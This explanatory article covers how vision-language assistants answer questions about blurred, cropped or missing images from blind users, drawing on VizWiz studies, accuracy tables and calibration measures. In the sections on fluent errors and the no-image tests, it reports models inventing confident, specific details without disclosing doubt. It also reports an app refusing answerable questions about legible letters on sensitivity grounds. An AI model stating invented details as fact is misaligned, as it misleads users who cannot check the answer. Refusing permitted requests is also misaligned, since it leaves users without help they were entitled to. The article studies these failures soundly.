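# How vision-language assistants disclose uncertainty about poor images, and how hedged answers are judged

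## Poor photographs and the replies an assistant can give

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and replies in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, as does Be My AI, an app for blind and low-vision (BLV) people. A user photographs a can, a letter or a thermostat and asks a question about it. Often the photograph doesn't show the answer, for example because the label is out of focus or the expiry date is on the other side of the packet. The assistant still has to reply, and its wording determines whether the user learns how weak the evidence was.

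Before a model can process a photograph, software divides it into a grid of blocks. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use the Claude models, each block is 28 by 28 pixels and becomes one "visual token", a unit that the model processes alongside the question. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models. From the image and the question, the model computes probabilities for the next word of its reply, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. This procedure can produce a reply even when the picture doesn't contain the answer, because a blurred label yields tokens just as a sharp one does, and some next word is always more probable than the rest.

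Detail can also disappear before the model processes the image, because many systems shrink large photographs. According to Anthropic, a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 1,456 by 819 for older Claude models and to 2,576 by 1,449 for newer ones. Letters 20 pixels tall in the original end up about 8 and 13 pixels tall, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps the original dimensions by default for all but enormous images, so this loss depends on the model and its settings. Anthropic warns developers that Claude might hallucinate (state details with no basis in the image) when a picture is rotated, very small or of low quality. OpenAI warns them that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text.

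### Why the photographs are poor

Many blind and low-vision (BLV) users cannot check the screen, as a sighted person would, to see whether a photograph needs retaking. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 BLV people in the United States who use AI tools to describe images. About two-thirds called taking a good photograph the hardest part of the process, and 54 of the 86 typically needed two or three photographs to identify a product. Only six rated themselves very or extremely confident that they knew the reason when a tool reported that a picture was too poor.

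Some users judge whether a photograph was bad from the output it produces. One participant quoted in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) took a garbled passage as a sign of a bad photograph, unless it looked like the usual mistakes of text-recognition software. This method depends on errors being obvious, but a vision-language model can turn an unreadable label into a fluent sentence.

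### The VizWiz dataset

Much of the research on these photographs goes back to VizWiz, a phone application released in May 2011. A blind user took a picture, recorded a spoken question and waited for an answer, often from a remote worker. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built a public dataset from the questions that users had agreed to share. They removed entries with fewer than two words and anything that might identify a person or offend a viewer, such as faces, addressed mail, prescriptions and nudity, which left 31,173 questions. The dataset therefore under-represents personal letters and prescription labels, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

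The questions have a median length of five words, and the most common is "What is this?" Others are about the type of soup in a can, the expiry date of a product or the temperature setting of an oven.

For each question, the team collected ten new answers from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers had to answer with a brief phrase rather than a sentence. Their instructions were to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor (all white, all black or too blurry) and "unanswerable" if they could not answer the question from the picture. A question counts as unanswerable if at least half of its ten answers are either of these labels, which is true of 28.63% of the questions.

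Answerability in VizWiz is therefore decided by vote, so if four workers write "unsuitable image" and six name a soup, the question counts as answerable. Workers who lacked specific knowledge, such as the breed of a dog, were also instructed to give their best guess. They could click "maybe" when asked whether they had answered correctly, but they could not note in the answer itself that the word "soup" was legible and the flavour was not. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) lists slightly different totals for a later release, with 20,523 training, 4,319 validation and 8,000 test questions. In that release, 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions are unanswerable.

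In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five workers label the flaws in each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs, and counted a label if at least two workers chose it. Poor framing affected 55.6% of the photographs, blur 41.0% and wrong rotation 17.5%. Darkness, glare and fingers over the lens each affected about 6% or less. For 14.8% of the photographs, at least two workers could not recognise the content. Because a label needs only two of the five votes, the same photograph can count as both badly framed and free of flaws.

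A smaller, newer sample gave different results. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), 92% of 316 photographs from BLV users were free of blur, but 64% had poor lighting. The rating rules may explain part of the difference, since the 2024 study counted uneven light and shadows as poor lighting, while Chiu and colleagues asked only whether a picture was too bright or too dark. Better phone cameras may explain some of the rest. The two studies' results are closest on framing, with only about half of the newer photographs showing the whole subject without obstruction.

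### Lost, missing and ambiguous evidence

Blur and darkness can make a label illegible even when it faces the camera. Poor framing leaves the needed information out of the picture, as when the edge of the frame cuts off the flavour or the user photographs the back of a box whose date is on the lid. A photograph can also be sharp and complete but still allow several answers, as when three jars stand on a counter and the user asks, "What is this?"

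These problems have different remedies. More light or a steadier hand may make a blurred label readable, but a sharper photo of the back of the box still won't show its lid. For the three jars, the user needs to say which one they are asking about.

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) made similar distinctions in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* They asked workers why people had given differing answers to 44,955 visual questions. Of these, 29,921 came from VizWiz and the rest from VQA 2.0, a dataset of everyday photographs with questions from sighted people. Their nine possible reasons include "low quality image", "answer not present" (for a good image that lacks the answer) and "ambiguous" (for a good image and a valid question with more than one reading). Low quality applied to 23.8% of the VizWiz questions and 2.6% of those from VQA 2.0. Ambiguity was far more common,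 at 81.3% across the two sets, but that figure covers only questions on which people's answers differed, and it includes cases where the question's wording caused the ambiguity. An earlier study, *Visual Question* (2016), lists ambiguous questions and ambiguous visual content separately.

Chiu and colleagues found that 30.2% of unanswerable VizWiz questions had an unrecognisable photograph, and they attribute the rest to content missing from the frame. The 30.2% figure probably understates the role of blur, since a worker can recognise "a can on a table" in a picture whose lettering is illegible. Of the questions about unrecognisable photographs, 58.7% were unanswerable, so crowd workers still gave usable answers to about four in ten. A question about colour, for example, can be answered from a heavily blurred picture. Whether a question can be answered depends on the question as well as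 the photograph, so a filter that rejects every bad picture will also discard questions that the picture could have answered.

The benchmark *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) divides the causes more finely. It labels 926 unanswerable questions about unedited photographs, allowing more than one cause for each. The relevant detail was too small or too coarse in 52% of the questions and hidden from view in 44%. Cropping and unreadable text each accounted for about 11%, and absent objects for just under 10%. In 2%, the question needed information that no photograph could supply. *VB* (2026), another benchmark, is also based on the observation that even a model with perfect vision cannot answer a question about something occluded, outside the frame or not visual at all.

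### Replies to a blurred can

Suppose a blind user photographs a can from the pantry and asks what is in it. The can holds pears. The photograph shows a yellow label with a picture of pale fruit, and all the lettering is blurred. An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Possible wording | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain guess | "These are canned peaches." | The wrong fruit, with no warning |
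| Hedged guess | "These are probably canned peaches." | The wrong fruit, with a warning of unclear strength |
| Partial answer | "This is a can of fruit. The name of the fruit is not readable." | Enough to rule out soup, but not peaches |
| Answer failure with a reason | "I can't tell what is in the can, because the lettering is out of focus." | The cause of the problem |
| Request for a new photograph | "Please hold the can farther from the camera and take another picture." | A next step, which takes time |
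| Abstention | "I can't answer that." | Nothing to act on |

A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "probably" or "it might be". A partial answer states what the image supports and either omits the rest or marks it as unsupported. An answer failure is a statement, anywhere in the reply, that the image settles only part of the question or none of it. An abstention is a whole reply in which the assistant gives no answer because the evidence is too weak.

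A reply can fit more than one row of the table. An answer failure with a reason is also an abstention if no answer accompanies it, and one reply may contain both a guess and an admission. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a reply about pasta sauce that gives a tentative identification and then warns about illegible text.

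A request for a new photograph helps only if the user can carry it out. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 47 people commented on Be My AI's feedback about photographs, and 26 of them had good experiences. The other 21 gave mixed or negative reports, often because the feedback did not explain how to fix the picture. "It's not enough to just say the photo's not of good quality," one wrote. People who have been blind since birth may have no experience with framing or lighting.

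Refusals on safety grounds can look like abstentions. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 BLV people for two weeks in late 2024 as they used an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The app declined to answer 59 of 549 answerable questions, often because the model treated the content, such as a name on a letter, as sensitive. When text was unreadable, the model tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway. Anyone who only counted declined questions would mistake the refusals about legible letters for caution and overlook the answers the app gave about illegible text.

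The same researchers called a reply "partially correct" if it omitted something but contained nothing false, and "partially incorrect" if it mixed true and false details. For the blurred can, "a can of fruit" is partially correct and "a yellow can of peaches" is partially incorrect.

### Confidence and calibration

Whether a guess is worth giving depends on how likely it is to be right. A model's stated confidence is the certainty it expresses in its reply, as a number or in words. Researchers compute its internal confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer. The two can differ, and the user normally sees only the stated one.

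Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model names the contents of a hundred cans and says it is 70% sure of each answer. If about 70 answers are right, the model is well calibrated at that level; if 40 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration describes many answers together, so nobody can judge it from a single reply. It is harder to judge when the model expresses confidence in words, because "probably" has no fixed percentage.

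Users can't tell which answers to doubt from good calibration alone. A model that answers correctly for 70% of all photographs could attach "70%" to every reply, whether the picture is sharp or blurred, and be perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also measure error-detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model with a constant "70%" would score roughly 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

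Developers can set a confidence threshold below which the assistant gives no answer. Raising the threshold blocks more wrong guesses but also some right ones.

### What a wrong guess costs, and what silence costs

The pears in the example come from a real case. A respondent to Garg and colleagues described an AI tool that identified canned pears as peaches, in a household where the husband is severely allergic to peaches. Such an error is hard to catch because the tool correctly identifies a can of fruit and gets only the kind of fruit wrong. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones, which is difficult when a wrong answer sounds just like a correct one.

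Cautious answers can also fail users. Another respondent complained of a tool that identified a product as "beans" without naming the type, which was accurate but unhelpful. Asked how often they met various errors, respondents rated accurate descriptions that lacked critical information as the most frequent, with a mean of 3.82 on a six-point scale, against 3.24 for inaccurate descriptions. The ranking may understate inaccurate descriptions, because a blind user notices a missing detail at once but may never discover a false one. Even so, it is evidence against treating a vague reply as a safe default.

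By default, models usually guess. He and Chen gave eight open models and three commercial ones questions that the accompanying photographs could not answer. The open models abstained on 11.4% of them on average and the commercial models on 16.3%. When asked directly whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models 94.9%. He and Chen suspect that training causes the guessing, because it mostly rewards replies with content. But the direct question also made the commercial models reject nearly a third of the questions that the photographs could answer. A user who had sent a legible photograph of a can would then have to take another or find someone to read the can.

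## What blur, cropping and rotation do to accuracy

A vision-language model can misidentify a product because it doesn't know the product or because the photograph is poor. To measure the effect of the photograph, Garg and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment on product pictures from VizWiz. They kept pictures that each showed a single product, if most crowd workers had managed to caption the picture and the researchers could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching online for the packaging. Of the 1,859 remaining photographs, 729 had no significant flaws. The other 1,130 had at least one flaw that workers largely agreed on, but people could still recognise the product.

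The team labelled each photograph with the product's type, brand and variety where these applied, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". Four models then captioned every photograph: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. The last two are open models, which anyone can download and run. Four researchers checked the 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one. A caption counted as correct only if it contained all the labelled details and no serious false ones. The table gives the share of correct captions.

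| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Poor (all) | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
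| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 failed on about one in 66 good photographs and one in four poor ones. All four models did well on good pictures of similar household goods, so gaps in product knowledge probably explain little of the drop. Nearly 60% of the poor photographs had more than one flaw. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 82.8% on photographs with a single flaw and 69.4% on those with more than one, while Molmo's was 48.3% and 27.8%. GPT-4.1 scored lower on photographs with blur and rotation than on those with blur, rotation and cropping, but some of the groups are small, so this difference may be due to chance.

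### What a fall in odds means

Garg and colleagues estimated the effect of each flaw using logistic regression, which expresses effects as changes in odds. The odds of a correct caption are the number of correct captions for each incorrect one. GPT-4.1 captioned 718 good photographs correctly and 11 incorrectly, so its odds were about 65 to 1. On photographs whose only flaw was blur, it captioned 112 correctly and 31 incorrectly, so its odds were 3.6 to 1. This is a 94% drop in odds, while accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

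Llama's odds fell by less, dropping 84% from 6.2:1 to about 1:1. Yet its accuracy fell by 36 points because it started lower. A large fall in odds can mean a modest or a severe loss of accuracy, depending on the starting point.

In the regression that covers all four models, blur cut the odds of a correct caption by 88.3%, poor framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. These figures apply most directly to GPT-4.1, the regression's baseline, and to photographs with no other flaw. Separate regressions for each model found different flaws to be the most harmful: blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama, poor framing for Gemini, and rotation for Molmo, whose odds of a correct caption fell by 91.5%.

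A second flaw did less damage than the first. GPT-4.1 correctly captioned 71.1% of photographs that were both blurred and poorly framed, whereas its accuracy would have fallen to about 22% if each flaw had cut its odds independently. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a picture is bad enough, further damage matters less. Their selection of photographs may also contribute, because they discarded any picture whose product they could not identify, which probably removed many of the worst combinations. For the same reason, accuracy on all the photographs users send is likely to be lower than the table suggests.

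The product's packaging also affected accuracy. A large panel of text, such as a nutrition label, cut the odds of a correct caption by 43.5%. A rounded label, as on a can or bottle, had no significant effect on its own.

### Fluent and specific errors

Four models captioned a blurred photograph of a can of Great Value light red kidney beans, and the three wrong captions were as detailed as the correct one. GPT-4.1 identified the can correctly. Gemini described a can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and gave the supposed wording on the label. Llama recognised the Great Value brand but called the contents tomato soup, and Molmo reported turkey chili from a brand it called Honeysuckle Hill.

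Another photograph shows a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero, with the word "Sprite" outside the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. All four correctly identified a box of twelve cans of sugar-free soft drink but named a brand that the picture did not show.

A caption can also get the type of product right and the variety wrong. GPT-4.1 and Molmo described a package of 90% lean ground beef as 93% lean, and Gemini described it as 96% lean, although the correct number was visible in a corner of the picture. Llama identified a box of instant oatmeal with raisins, dates and walnuts as Quaker Old Fashioned Oats, a different product from the same brand. The tool that called canned pears peaches made the same kind of error.

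Small changes in a photo could determine whether a model captioned it correctly. In one photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, half of the "M" was outside the frame. Llama and Molmo read the name as "Aucinex", while GPT-4.1 and Gemini got the name right but left out "maximum strength". When the camera moved slightly so that the whole letter was visible, three of the four models captioned the box correctly, though the photo was still blurred and sideways.

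### Limits of the experiment

The experiment doesn't measure how often the models would warn users by default. The prompt asked for "clear, direct, and objective language", ruled out vague adjectives and adverbs, and told the models not to mention blur or partly visible objects, which left them little room to hedge or explain what was wrong with the picture.

A few captions still included warnings. Llama began one by saying that the image was out of focus. GPT-4.1 described a can of Manwich sloppy joe sauce, whose label curved out of view, as "what appears to be a tomato-based product" and added that the brand was not fully visible. Gemini called the same can Campbell's condensed tomato soup. The researchers marked both captions incorrect because neither correctly identified the product or the brand. GPT-4.1's failure rate of 25.1% on poor photographs therefore includes both false statements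 and partial answers.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages don't measure the error rates of assistants in late 2026. The team ran Llama and Molmo in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. Most of the photographs show American products, which probably favours models trained largely on English-language web pages.

### How a model can answer from expectation

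Missing letters don't always lead to an error. In a badly framed picture of a detergent bag, GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly completed the fragments "Tid" and "DS" as "Tide Pods" by combining what was visible with what usually accompanies it. Much the same process may have produced the answer "Pepsi Zero" for a blue box with the word "zero" on it.

Answering from expectation means relying on what is usually true instead of on the picture. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. A model that uses the picture estimates p(A | Q, V), the probability of each answer given both the question and the image. A model that ignores the picture estimates only p(A | Q), the probability of each answer given the question. Ignoring the picture increases the average prediction error in training by the amount of information that the image adds once the question is known:

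I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. If most questions about yellow fruit cans in the training data have the answer "peaches", a model can answer "peaches" every time and do fairly well. Training then only weakly rewards reading the label.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds two reasons why such behaviour might develop. Developers usually build a vision-language model around a language model that already predicts text well, so the part that processes images receives a weak training signal. The training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do without an image. The paper's hypothesis is that the model replaces the missing image with the kind that its training data make likely.

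The image raised accuracy in all ten of the paper's domains, by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points depending on the subject. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This share overstates how well any single model does without the image, because it includes lucky guesses and five models had a chance to make one on each question.

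### Tests with damaged and altered images

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the picture seven open models needed. Their main benchmark was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The models answered 94% to 98% of the questions correctly with intact pictures, and 50% to 57% with no picture. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, so the models depended on the image.

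The models needed surprisingly little of the picture, with accuracy still at 76% to 81% when three-quarters of it was blacked out. The researchers also mixed the pictures with random noise, which they call "blur" although it looks more like heavy static than an out-of-focus photo. At the stronger noise setting, accuracy ranged from 54% to 75%.

These scores alone don't prove that the models were guessing, since the remaining quarter of a photograph may show the object. Lan and colleagues therefore took questions about objects in the photographs and blacked out only those objects. The models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time. A black patch in the shape of a dog still reveals a dog, so the researchers also covered the whole rectangle around each object. The "yes" rate fell to between 44% and 84%.

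The clearest evidence comes from a third change, in which an image editor replaced the object with something unrelated. The right answer was now "no", but six models said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because the surrounding scene made the original object seem likely. This resembles the Sprite Zero photograph, where a familiar box and the word "zero" suggested a brand that wasn't visible. However, POPE only asks about whole objects, so a model that answers well about a mostly black picture may still fail to read small print.

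### The "unknown" option

A yes-or-no format forces a guess, so Lan and colleagues repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option. The table shows how often each model chose it.

| Model | Intact image | No image | 75% blacked out | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
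| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% |

Gemma and the largest Qwen model chose "unknown" for about four in five noisy pictures. That was reasonable, because when they had to answer yes or no under heavy noise, their accuracy was the lowest of the seven models, at 54% and 60%. But neither ever chose "unknown" when there was no picture, and both rarely did when most of the picture was black.

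Visible damage across the whole picture may therefore make a model more likely to express uncertainty than missing content does. If that pattern holds for ordinary photographs, poor framing could be especially risky, because the part of the label inside the frame can look sharp. The experiment used only artificial damage and open models, so it doesn't show whether commercial assistants behave the same way. It also recorded only the option each model chose, so it can't detect shifts in probability that leave the answer unchanged.

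### Tests with no image

Newer commercial models have also described images they were not given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. When they added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

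The invented details could be specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it produced a reminder to check the date on the milk. When asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish at one setting and Chinese at another. GPT-5, the automated judge, was instructed only to check whether a reply mentioned a missing image or uncertainty. A reply that gave general information without describing a picture would also have counted as a failure, so the rate may be somewhat too high.

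In *Introducing GPT-5*, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported testing two of its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with the images removed. The earlier model, o3, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models can learn to be overconfident because training rewards them for appearing to complete a task.

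The 9% and the average of more than 60% are not directly comparable, because the questions differed and Asadi and colleagues averaged over several models, some with little or no reasoning enabled. They also found that the models noticed a missing image more often in consumer chat apps than through the developer interface. When they added the text "Number of attachments: 1" to the message, the models invented descriptions in the apps about as often as through the developer interface. A user whose upload fails may therefore get a warning in one app and an invented description in another that runs on the same model.

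An assistant that gets better at handling missing images won't necessarily get better at handling blurred ones. An app can check whether a file is attached, but it has no equally simple way to check whether the lettering on a can is legible. The "unknown" results also show that a model can respond to one kind of missing evidence but not another.

### Why accuracy can hide the problem

When a model answers from expectation rather than from the image, it is often correct, which makes such answers hard to detect. Asadi and colleagues tested four commercial models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. Part of that is luck, because most of the questions were multiple-choice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and about 48% without. The researchers describe the questions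 as having four options each, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The wording of the questions and the model's background knowledge added roughly another 23 points.

The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. It was less accurate in most categories than when it had answered as though it could see an image. A developer who looked only at accuracy on these tests would therefore have no reason to prefer a model that acknowledges a missing image.

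Researchers can check whether a model is answering from expectation by asking each question twice, once with the image and once without. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label replies, but treats the label as indirect evidence because a reply alone doesn't show whether the model used the picture. Matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the picture. A model will probably call a banana yellow with or without a photograph, and the photograph may well show a yellow banana.

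How useful a guess from expectation is depends on what the user wants to know. A few letters and a familiar colour scheme may be enough to identify a common detergent, but they don't help with an expiry date, because otherwise identical packets can carry different dates. If the date is illegible, a model that states one anyway will almost certainly be wrong.

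## Whether confidence falls as the image gets worse

A wrong guess about a can in a blurred photograph would do less harm if the model's confidence fell with picture quality, because the assistant could hedge or ask for a new photograph. Researchers test whether confidence falls by damaging pictures in steps and comparing accuracy with confidence at each step. Confidence usually falls much less than accuracy, but the gap depends on the model, the kind of damage and how researchers measure confidence.

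### How researchers obtain a confidence score

Researchers get a model's stated confidence by asking for it along with the answer. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, asked models to rate their confidence in each answer between 0 and 100%. Not every model follows this instruction. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tried three prompts on SmolVLM, a small open model, with five photographs each. Only one of the fifteen replies contained a usable number. The rest were bare answers such as "Pho."

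For internal confidence, Ferdous averages the probabilities that the model gave to the T tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer:

c = (1/T) × Σ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), summed over t = 1 to T

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and x is the image and the question. Suppose a model gives "canned" a probability of 0.98 and then "peaches" a probability of 0.50. The mean token probability is 0.74. The easy word raises the score, although the user needs to know which fruit is in the can. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product of the T token probabilities, which is 0.70 here. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can use the probability of the chosen option's letter.

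None of these scores is the probability that the answer is true. A model may split its probability between "peaches" and "sliced peaches", which lowers the score even though both answers name the same fruit. Many commercial services also do not return token probabilities. Only two of the six proprietary models tested in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) returned them. Other methods compare repeated answers to the same question or read a model's hidden states.

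### Why a well-calibrated score can be useless

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into M bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summed over m = 1 to M

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the number of answers in total. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The table applies the formula to two invented models that each name the contents of 100 cans.

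| Model and photographs | Correct answers | Confidence | ECE | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model, sharp photographs | 90 | 90% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Constant model, dark photographs | 22 | 90% for every answer | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Varying model, sharp photographs | 90 | 80% when right, 60% when wrong | 0.24 | 1.0 |

On sharp photographs, the constant model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence can't be used to flag its errors, as with the earlier model that always gave "70%". The varying model has a far worse ECE because it is underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong, but a 70% threshold would block all its errors and none of its correct answers. The constant model's ECE is poor only when the photographs are dark and most of its answers are wrong.

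Real models can come close to the constant one. In a follow-up study, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) measured stated and internal confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model from Alibaba. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. Internal confidence, measured on the same answers, had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a much better AUROC, 0.95. A developer who compared only the ECEs would choose stated confidence, even though it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

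### Three commercial models from 2023 and 2024

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately hard questions and 13 counting tasks. They showed the models each picture undamaged and with each of three kinds of damage (random noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression) at five severities. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, which let them use open questions rather than multiple choice.

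On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence was above accuracy for every model, severity and kind of damage. ECE rose clearly under noise but only a little under blur and compression. The models made more errors on the hard questions, and the trend was clearer, with ECE rising under all three kinds of damage. Severity alone explained between 68% and 95% of the variation in ECE, depending on the model and the damage.

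Confidence could fall unevenly, as two cases show. Claude correctly identified the location of a bridge in a photograph as Kyoto, with 90% confidence. As the researchers blurred the picture, its confidence in Kyoto fell to 70%, then it switched to Lake Como in Italy at 75%, and finally it answered "Lake" at 60%. GPT-4 Vision noticed a tag on a sheep's ear in the clean picture. As noise increased, it reported that nothing was unusual, once with 100% confidence, and then reported a blue blanket with 90%. It said the picture was too distorted only at the highest noise level, where it gave a confidence of 30%.

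GPT-4 Vision refused to answer questions about blurred pictures more often than the other two models, and it also had the lowest ECE. Borszukovszki and colleagues conclude that refusing can improve calibration. Part of the improvement occurs because they excluded refused questions from both accuracy and ECE, so each refusal on a hopeless picture removed a probable error. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Vision gave better confidence scores for the questions it did answer. Refusals also depended on the kind of damage. The models recognised heavy blur more readily than heavy noise, which they sometimes misidentified as a painting made of dots. Eight of Gemini's refusals came from its safety filter, probably because it misclassified distorted pictures as explicit.

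The models almost never refused to count. Out of 208 requests each, GPT-4 Vision refused nine, Gemini two and Claude none. The researchers asked for a range that would contain the true number with 95% certainty, but most of the time fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. Damaging the pictures made little difference, since the models already failed on clean ones.

### Stated and internal confidence in two small models

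Those commercial models didn't provide token probabilities, so nobody could check whether their internal confidence would have revealed the errors. Ferdous ran this check on two open models of about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify the dish in 100 food photos, choosing from four options each time. Software simulated six faults of phone pictures: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and lost resolution. Both models saw every photo clean and with each fault at three severities, and gave 3,800 answers in total.

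Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The AUROC of its internal confidence was 0.92 to 0.99 in most conditions and lower under glare. The table lists the clean photographs and every condition in which the model made at least five errors.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong compression | 95% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
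| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium loss of resolution | 95% | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium glare | 93% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Some of the headline figures rest on very few errors. Ferdous describes the difference between the internal score and stated confidence as statistically robust in four conditions, including the clean photographs. Accuracy was 99% in all four, so each comparison depends on about one wrong answer. The seven damaged conditions in the table with 5 to 13 errors are better evidence. The internal score also did better in these, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.97 against 0.50 to 0.88 for stated confidence.

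Neither confidence score was reliable in severe low light. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence dropped by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. Its internal AUROC fell to 0.62, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% and its internal AUROC to 0.54. SmolVLM's internal confidence was a weaker guide to correctness than Qwen2-VL's throughout, and in several conditions it was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

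Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's confidence scores by one fixed setting. A setting fitted on clean photographs cut the ECE of stated confidence on such photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. Rescaling can raise or lower a constant score, but it can't make the score vary with the picture.

### Larger and compressed models

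The follow-up study tested whether a bigger model would do better. It used the same kinds of damage and compared three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Two were quantized, meaning they store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions, from 5,700 answers in total.

| Version | Accuracy | Replies with a stated confidence | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
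|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

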